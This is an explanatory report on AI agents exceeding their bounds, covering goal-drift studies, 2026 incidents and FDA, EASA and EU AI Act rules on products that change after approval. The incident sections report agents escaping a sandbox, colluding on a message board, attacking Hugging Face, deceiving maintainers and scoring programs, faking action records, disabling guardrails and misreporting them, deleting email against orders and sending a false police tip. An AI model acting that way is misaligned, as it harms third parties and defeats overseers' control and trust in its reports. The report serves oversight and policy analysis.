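In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra's targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

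OpenAI reports in its system card for Astra that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of its evidence is a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex. Socket reports that this simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra, roughly one per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 about Sol. In one of these cases, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages.

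Both findings can be correct. Ordinary programming jobs may seldom offer a chance to attack, so a model can improve on those jobs while becoming more dangerous where the chance exists. More frequent attacks may also partly reflect greater skill. A separate measure of capability, like the unrestricted runs in ScopeBench, would help to show whether they do.

Astra's predecessors also broke rules in tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also investigated a real security incident, in which it found that agents had exceeded the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs.

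### How long a goal holds

Agents on long tasks can also drift from their goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. For example, an agent assigned to check other agents' answers may reject ones that already satisfy the user's request.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by putting four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The model then received emails and news articles urging the other goal, but never a direct order to pursue it. The drift score is the share of the budget that the model put into stocks serving its assigned goal without this pressure, minus the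 share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the pressure had a large effect. Over 30 simulated quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Nearly all the drift disappeared when the model was told that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other.

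The models did worse in a harder version of the test, in which each pursued the opposite goal as a temporary step for up to 64 quarters and then had to return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs, and its only failure in the hardest conditions was not selling a few old ones. It kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), about the length of a novel.

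Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying their own earlier actions. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. When they instead filled the record with meaningless replies in the agent's name, more replies led to more drift. Most of the correlations they used to test this explanation were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive.

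Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the goal. Other models often identified the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively.

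In a further test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 steps, changing the goal from profit to emissions. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently continued to pursue profit. If an agent has a long history, installing a better model or correcting the instructions may not restore the intended behaviour while the old record remains in its context.

Drift is not always bad. Menon and colleagues also simulated a hospital emergency department in which the agent's instructions were to treat insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the most serious cases first. Most recent models resisted the pressure and so had low drift scores. These scores measure how closely an agent follows its instructions, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted in this case.

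Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that a model's trained values affect the direction of drift. Their agents handled 12 programming requests under a rule that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued against the rule. One rule told the agent to save time by not rechecking users' logins before sensitive operations. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in all ten runs. The models mostly kept to rules that favoured security, with exceptions including Grok Code Fast 1, which exported personal data after comments urged it to.

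Even drift towards security is a risk, because anyone who can write a comment in the code could use a false security warning to make the agent disobey. Suppliers could do the same to the purchasing agent through their websites. The programs were small and the rules somewhat artificial, so the rates may not carry over to commercial work. The experiments still show that a developer who checks only an agent's first few actions can miss a rule that it will later break every time.

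### Agents without a task

Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied agents whose instructions said that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Whenever an agent finished a reply, the software restarted it with its earlier messages and a persistent memory. The agent could write to a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply.

Across 18 runs with six models, the agents settled into carrying out their own projects, running experiments on how they think, or speculating about their own nature. Some models chose the same kind of activity in every run. If an owner gives an agent no goal, the goal it chooses may therefore depend largely on how the developer trained the model, and the owner could partly predict it by watching a few runs. But Szeider set several of the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs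 alike. The instructions also listed no forbidden actions, so the study does not show whether agents that choose their own projects respect limits.

### Creativity against control

Some researchers want AI systems that keep finding new things to do. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this open-ended search and take biological evolution as its model. Such a search might invent new learning algorithms or, most ambitiously, design a general AI. They argue that it raises its own safety problem, which is whether people can control its creativity productively and predictably. A designer who tightly specifies the acceptable results also rules out many of the surprises that make the search worthwhile.

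*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that guidance can stop working as the system changes, so people must keep revising it. If the purchasing agent were free to invent its own ways of saving money, a rule against subscriptions would not stop it from buying paper in bulk and reselling the surplus.

This is an argument about design, not a measurement, and it applies more strongly to some limits than to others. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine could say that its code would run inside a sandbox, even though they could not say which features it would invent. Controlling what a search discovers may require giving up some creativity, but controlling where it can act sacrifices much less, at least until someone uses a discovery.

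*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) suggests borrowing methods from reinforcement learning, such as impact regularisation, which penalises a system for large effects on its surroundings. However, a system may still cause such effects if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

### Where a change of goal comes from

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, including Jilk, identifies four ways in which an advanced AI's goals might change. In motivation drift, the system comes to value something because it has led to rewards, as people learn to value money. In representation drift, the goal stays the same but the system's understanding of it changes, as it would if someone who values pets decided that cows are pets too. The other two are deliberate. A system may edit its motivations to make them easier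 to satisfy, or change its picture of the world so that its goals merely seem fulfilled.

The purchasing agent could change in each of these ways. It might start to seek discounts for their own sake, or decide that "office supplies" includes furniture. If it could edit its own code, it might lower its standard for a full cupboard. It might also falsify the stock list it consults.

Herd and colleagues argue that each remedy worsens another risk. A developer can prevent motivation drift by writing fixed goals into the system, but the system will keep reinterpreting their wording as it learns. Letting values spread by association, as they do in people, protects against this. For example, a person who loses a religious faith may go on helping the poor because that has become valuable in itself. But the same flexibility lets a system learn to value easy substitutes for its goals.

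One possible defence against deliberate self-editing, studied by Everitt and colleagues, is for an agent to judge every change by its present goals. Herd and colleagues accept the logic but doubt that it is practical, because the agent would have to predict the results of everything it considers. They suggest that the agent might predict results only for actions and use quicker habits to direct its thinking.

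Their analysis rests largely on comparisons with human psychology, and they do not claim it is certain. It also does not cover a simpler kind of change seen in the investment experiments. The models' behaviour moved away from the goal as the record of their earlier actions grew, even though their weights did not change, they did not edit their goals, and the instructions often remained in their context word for word.

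### A limit on means without a fixed end

An externally enforced limit on an agent's actions can hold even when nobody has fixed the agent's goal. A payment card with a $500 limit works the same way whether the agent is buying paper or has decided to start a newsletter. A written rule that the agent must choose to obey is much weaker. Agents in ScopeBench and AuthorizationBench often broke such rules even though someone had given them a definite task.

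Limits are also harder to write when the agent chooses its own task. In AuthorizationBench, the user's instruction sets much of the boundary. For example, an agent asked to suggest emails for deletion has no authority to delete them. Without an instruction, only explicit prohibitions remain, and whoever writes them has to anticipate every project the agent might choose. Permissions that expire after their last use have the same problem, because nobody can tell which use is the last without knowing the remaining steps. The owner must grant either broad permissions for the whole run or narrow ones that rule out most projects.

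An agent can cause harm even when its limits hold perfectly. With $500, a browser and an email account, it could send a thousand unwanted messages to the company's customers without exceeding any permission.

An owner could instead let the agent propose a project, and grant permissions only after approving it. The agent's free choice then becomes a set task, and someone can write a list of permissions from its steps. Agents that asked first overstepped less often, which gives this arrangement some support. But an employee has to read each proposal carefully, and when Timothy Lee had to approve Claude Code's risky commands, he soon began approving everything.

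## Incidents in which real systems left their stated bounds

Outside planned experiments, several AI systems have broken limits that their developers or users thought were in place. In some incidents, the agent got past a working barrier. In others, people had set the barrier up wrongly or had never built one, and the agent carried on with its task. A developer who wants to promise better behaviour needs to know which happened, because designing a stronger barrier won't help if people don't set it up correctly.

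### A chatbot that learned from its users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote like a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was supposed to become better at conversation by talking to the public. Within a day it was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, explained two days later in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that the company had built filters, studied how different groups used the bot and stress-tested it. It had overlooked one kind of attack, which a group of users then coordinated. These precautions can support a promise of best efforts. Microsoft had published no exact limit on what Tay might post, and its tests covered the bot only as it was before these users interacted with it.

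Tay, the standard example of the danger of learning after release, is weaker evidence of that danger than people usually assume, because some of its worst posts appeared when users told it to repeat their words. A chatbot that did not learn after release could have done the same. Tay's posts were public, so people noticed the failure within hours.

### Two agents on people's own computers

OpenClaw is a free program that runs an agent on a user's computer and connects it to email, websites and other services. At the start of each session, the agent reads a persona file that describes its character and values. It can edit that file, so it can modify its own instructions without changing the model's weights.

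In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person who understands the code to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then looked up Shambaugh's work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

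The agent's anonymous owner later said that nobody had told it to write the post. The owner also released the agent's persona file, which included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The owner was unsure how some of the combative lines had got into the file. If the agent wrote them, self-modification contributed to the attack. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, or rule out that the owner had a larger part in the attack. Either way, the agent broke no barrier, because its owner had let it publish and had set no limit on what it could publish about people.

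In the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the record of the run grew too long for the model to read at once. The software condensed the record into a summary that left out Yue's instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk and continued when she sent messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

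A summary that reduces 100,000 words to 1,000 will keep a dozen-word rule only if the summarising step treats it as important. The purchasing agent could lose "ask before opening an account" in the same way, after months of obeying it. Yue's agent had permission to delete emails throughout, so her instruction was the only safeguard against deletion. If she had withheld that permission, the agent would still have been unable to delete emails after the summary.

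### Permission to use the internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. It had given them hacking challenges on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. The agents did not breach the sandbox that separated them from AISI's other systems, but AISI had left internet access open so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full ability.

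According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of the runs, taking 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on a maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

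This incident involved goal selection. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, but it adopted deception as a subgoal of solving the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the exercise, much like the tasks in ScopeBench. Other agents, however, did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. OpenAI, however, said its agents had violated rules on internet access, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both accounts can be true if the testers had a rule in mind that they never gave the agents. In that case, people had to decide afterwards which actions were out of scope, so the limit did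 not meet this report's standard for a bound. Deceiving a stranger into running malicious code is clearly out of scope, but the testers might have disagreed about a less extreme action.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent can do more than anyone meant to authorise. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats a security control. For authority failures, he proposes narrowing the agent's permissions at each step and tying each one to the task a person delegated. This resembles the expiring permissions in CreepScope and has the same difficulty.

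### Agents that broke out of isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents defeated security controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, to stop them from contacting one another. The task instructions also told them to use only the specified flaw.

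The agents found previously unknown weaknesses in a shared internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents also used it as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

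OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but its isolation also depended on the shared service having no serious flaws that the agents could find, and that assumption was false. Designers of physical safety systems face the same problem when they assume a dry road or a maximum inflow. Unlike physical hazards, however, AI agents can search for flaws in the systems meant to contain them.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as specified. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, which made up 93% of those discussed on the board during the incident. Most agents had already worked out the hidden code by cheating. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it as well, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn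 how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents obtained the code, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their authority. One paused because its instructions did not cover attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline, which it treated in its reasoning as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR looked at the 533 agents that were active on the board at the time and had been there for at least four hours before the attack, and found that more than 90% of them soon joined in.

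Goal selection was again the most visible cause, since the agents moved from solving a task to deceiving a scoring program and then to breaking into a company. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might help the group. Learning also contributed. OpenAI examined a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that attempts to probe surrounding systems and contact other agents became more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI thinks the attempts to contact other agents grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

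This learning took place before release, so a promise only to freeze the finished product's weights would not have prevented it. The message board also gave the agents a shared memory. An agent that started on 11 July could read what others had discovered over the previous three days, even though its weights had not changed and OpenAI had meant it to start alone.

### A barrier that was never there

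OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

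The statement "You have no internet access" describes a situation but does not forbid anything. While it is true, a model cannot reach real companies, so it hardly matters whether the model would obey a rule against attacking them. Once it was false, the models had an instruction to break into a target, an internet connection, and no stated limit on where to look.

Each model reacted differently to signs that its targets were real:

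| Model | What it did | When it saw signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a company database in four runs | Recognised the system as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

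Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and evidence. The research model stopped only after it had broken in, so stopping limited the damage but did not keep it within any bound.

Mythos 5's reasoning shows how a mistaken belief can remove a limit that the model would otherwise respect. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then took the 2026 date on the machines as proof that the environment was staged. Similarly, if the purchasing agent decided that its payment form was a practice version, it could order forty printers without intending to spend anything, and only the card's limit would stop it.

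In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It later gave a harsher assessment, citing biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a task. The two explanations are compatible, since the misconfiguration made the attacks possible and the models' reasoning helps explain why clear warning signs did not stop most of them.

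Anthropic also looked for cases like OpenAI's, in which a model breaks through a working barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found none among recent internal tests run inside its sandbox software, although models had used several misconfigurations there without compromising anything outside. This is mildly reassuring about the sandbox, but the search relied on automated monitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also reports that the four known break-ins all happened in environments that an outside partner had built.

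### Instructions with gaps, and guardrails within reach

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, some on US government agency websites. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that they included exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms and bypassing restrictions on public data. Anthropic considers these cases less severe than some of its earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world effect.

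Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description, and left the contact fields blank. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model had instructions not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but no explicit ban on submitting forms.

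A false tip can waste detectives' time and cast suspicion on an innocent person, so many people would call it destructive. But a program cannot reliably check whether an action is destructive. "Submit no forms" would have been a much better bound, since software can detect and block most submissions without judging their content, although the rule would also block harmless search forms.

An agent can also weaken a limit by changing the software that enforces it. Collins (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* that agents had done this and then told researchers that the guardrails were still on. This is a clear case of self-modification, similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed a check's markers. A developer who wants to promise that a guardrail is running should therefore check its status through a separate system rather than rely on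 the agent's report.

### How long the breaches went unnoticed

| Incident | When it began | When the responsible organisation noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's live-internet runs | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | A security alert about unusual data transfers |
| OpenAI's message boards | 12 May 2026 | Late May in part; full significance from 19 July | One team's observation, then security alerts |
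| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 23–24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Gathering records for METR |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Late September | Further review by Anthropic |

AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI had several earlier chances to act, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes as missed warning signs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to agents using the internal service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service failed a week later. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found a new way to communicate.

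OpenAI used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training, but did not run them on these tests. A later trial on the records showed that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing.

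The fourth Anthropic incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that the company's first review missed it because a separate batch of records had been left out. A developer who promises to search its logs also needs to show that the logs are complete.

Agents can make the records less reliable. METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, about 7%, contained faked records of an agent's actions. The agents were testing ways to deceive the scoring program. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. It also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

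### What an incident can disprove

One incident disproves a promise of result. If OpenAI had guaranteed that agents in its sandbox could not reach the internet, the guarantee would have been false by 26 May. An incident does not by itself disprove a promise of best efforts, because a careful developer can be unlucky. The incident reports are more useful than the incidents alone for judging a developer's efforts, because they list which precautions were missing. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI says it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

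Such reports also raise the standard for everyone else. A developer who left a test connected by mistake in April 2026 could say that few people expected a model to attack a real company as a result. After July, it is much harder for a developer to argue that it did enough to prevent such an attack or that the attack was unforeseeable.

### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

AISI counted breaches in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the difference does not measure how dangerous the agents were, because the two totals cover different kinds of runs. Every AISI run had an open connection. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the company has not said how many of those had an open connection. If 600 did, for example, the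 breach rate among them would be 1%.

AISI's 8% also combines models with very different rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have involved Mythos 5. That is 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5, 1 of 35 for Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is itself hard to use because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity, so the nine runs are closer to a few independent events.

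The Hugging Face intrusion has the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack. That is 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and 1.4% if there were 50,000. But nearly all the agents that had spent hours on the message board took part, so the overall rate depends mostly on how many agents found the board. That number could be zero one week and hundreds the next.

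Tests with safeguards switched off are also weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Customers seldom ask for anything like ExploitGym, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower still, but none of the incidents described here measures it.

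The public learns only about incidents that someone finds and discloses. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, mentions that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters made it public. Reports cluster in the second half of 2026 partly because agents became more capable and partly because Anthropic searched for earlier incidents. Its earliest known break-in happened in January, but it did not begin looking until 23 July.

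## How law and certification treat products that change after approval

In medicine and aviation, a company cannot sell certain products until a regulator has examined them. An approval normally covers only the version the regulator examined, and a product that keeps learning soon becomes a different version. American medical regulators deal with this by approving the product together with a plan for changing it. European aviation regulators have so far expected developers to stop the learning before approval.

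### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that helps doctors diagnose disease. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get one result in May and another in June. The AI software the FDA had authorised by 2019 was typically locked.

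A language model with fixed weights may not count as locked, because many products choose words partly at random and so can give different answers to the same question. The purchasing agent is even further from being locked, since its notes change what it does with the same web page.

The discussion paper also separates learning from updating. An algorithm learns how to change, for instance from new cases added to its training data, and is updated when the new version goes into use. A manufacturer can test the new version between these two steps. When the purchasing agent saves a note, there is no such interval for testing, because the note can affect its next order.

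Under the FDA's ordinary rules, a manufacturer must make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A device that retrained itself every week could have needed 52 submissions a year. The FDA therefore proposed that manufacturers define a "region of potential changes" around the original device and describe how they would make each change. The agency would review this plan once, and the manufacturer could then make the changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA had already tried this approach with some genetic sequencing tests.

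In December 2022, Congress gave predetermined change control plans for medical devices a legal basis in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no further application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The FDA may approve a plan only if the device is also safe and effective without any of the changes, so a manufacturer cannot rely on later learning to make up for a poor device.

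Section 515C also limits how far quality can slip from one product to the next. Many makers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the U.S. Code, the maker must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any planned changes. Otherwise a new product could be slightly worse than a device that had itself become slightly worse since approval.

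### An image reader with a change plan

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts. *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of an FDA webinar for manufacturers about the previous edition, illustrates the parts with an imaging system that highlights possible cancers while a doctor is looking at the tissue.

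| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer writes down | For the imaging system |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must reach | Retrain the software to detect lesions faster |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release | Sensitivity and specificity must stay above stated levels |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | Quicker results, against a risk of missed lesions |

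Sensitivity is the share of real lesions that the software highlights, and specificity is the share of healthy cases in which it highlights nothing. In the example, the manufacturer retrains the software on new images and makes it 20% faster, with accuracy statistically equivalent to the original. It can release this version without a new submission, as long as it keeps a record of the change. The manufacturer then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug that makes lesions visible. The plan does not cover this use, so the FDA must review that version before the manufacturer can sell it.

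The FDA's example gives no accuracy figures. Suppose the original sensitivity is 92%, and the plan requires the manufacturer to show with 95% confidence that each new version reaches at least 90%. If a new version finds 92% of the lesions in a test set of *n*, the lower limit on its true sensitivity is about

*0.92 − 1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08/n)*

With 200 lesions the limit is 88.8%, so the manufacturer cannot release the new version. With 500 it is 90.0%, which is just enough. But a version exactly as good as the original would fail about half the time, because its measured sensitivity would often be slightly below 92% by chance. The manufacturer would need about 1,100 lesions to give such a version an 80% chance of passing.

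The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the latest one, so that small losses in performance cannot add up unnoticed over several updates. It also recommends that manufacturers keep the test images from the software's developers and, if they reuse the images, explain how they will avoid fitting the software to them.

A plan should commit the manufacturer to recording any version that fails and not releasing it. The plan then works much like the gates that researchers propose for self-improving agents, except that a public authority reviews the plan beforehand. The manufacturer may retest a failed version only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if a camera was broken, but every retest gives a bad version another chance to pass.

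The FDA can enforce these plans. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, warns that departing from an authorised plan may make a device "adulterated" or "misbranded", legal terms for products a company may not sell. The FDA can then seek a court order or seize the devices. Under the approval route for the riskiest devices, the FDA must also reject a plan if the manufacturer's production controls do not meet its rules.

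With such a plan, the manufacturer promises to change the software only in the listed ways and to release only versions that pass the listed tests. In contract terms, this is a promise of result about the manufacturer's own conduct, and the manufacturer can keep it without foreseeing what the software will learn. The tests set a minimum standard only for average behaviour. Software with 90% sensitivity still misses one lesion in ten, and nobody can predict which one.

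Hospitals also need to know that their software has changed. The FDA recommends that labels mention the plan and describe each change made under it. It asks manufacturers whether they will let users decline an update, whether they can restore the previous version, and whether they will run earlier patients' data through the new software, since it might not clear everyone the old version did.

### Devices that retrain themselves

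In the example, the manufacturer's staff could examine each new version before release. The FDA's guidance also covers software that installs its own updates, which the agency calls continuous learning. It acknowledges that this is more complex, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates, and urges them to discuss such plans with FDA staff before applying.

The FDA reported in 2024 that most of the submissions with change plans it had reviewed were for devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer can retrain such software by hand and then lock it again, so this does not show that the FDA has authorised a device that learns continuously. The example devices in the FDA's guidance are all hypothetical. The agency recommends that each device's public summary describe its change plan, so outsiders should be able to check which plans allow automatic updates.

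A manufacturer may also want the software to adapt separately at each hospital. The FDA allows for this, but the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a change. Separate versions are much harder to test. A hospital that sees 40 lesions a year would need more than 12 years to collect the 500 used in the calculation above. The manufacturer could test on images from elsewhere, but the results would be weaker evidence of how the software performs on the local patients for whom it was changed.

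### Aircraft that do not learn in flight

Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports growing interest in change plans outside the United States. European aviation has been stricter. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Developers must finish training the model and freeze it before approval. The paper excludes learning in operation, so developers have no agreed way to get that learning approved.

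An airline can still collect data in flight, and the developer can use it to retrain the model on the ground. The retrained model then counts as a change to an approved design. European rules class such a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. Any other change is major and requires closer examination.

This strictness makes sense because aviation requires failure rates too low to confirm by testing even one frozen version, let alone every version a learning system passes through in flight. However, a frozen model that misreads new runway markings will keep misreading them until the developer retrains it and obtains approval. A model that learned in flight might correct the error after a few landings, but it might also develop a worse one.

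In November 2025 EASA published its first formal rule proposal on trustworthy AI. It builds on the concept paper and seems to still exclude learning in operation.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats learning in use as an ordinary feature of AI. Its definition covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and its preamble describes adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets a system change while in use. The word "may" means that an invoice reader that no longer learns can also count as an AI system.

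The Act's rules on continued learning apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. A ranking system might learn from how well a company's employees perform. If it underrates applicants with career breaks, the company will hire few of them, and the system will have few examples of their success to learn from. The provider's duty to reduce this risk is closer to a promise of best efforts than to a promise that the rankings will be fair.

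Article 43(4) resembles the American change plan. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

The main difference is who checks the plan. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, providers do the assessment themselves. A provider could therefore write a plan, judge it adequate and start using it before any outsider has read it, although the authorities can ask for the documentation later. FDA staff review each plan, and often revise it with the manufacturer, before the device goes on sale.

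These duties do not bind providers yet. For the listed uses, they were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, they now start on 2 August 2028.

### Changes that nobody listed

Change plans suit learning that a manufacturer has planned. The makers of the imaging system know that the weights will change and that the new data will be more images of the same kind. They also know which measures of accuracy must not get worse. The plans work less well when a system acquires an ability nobody expected.

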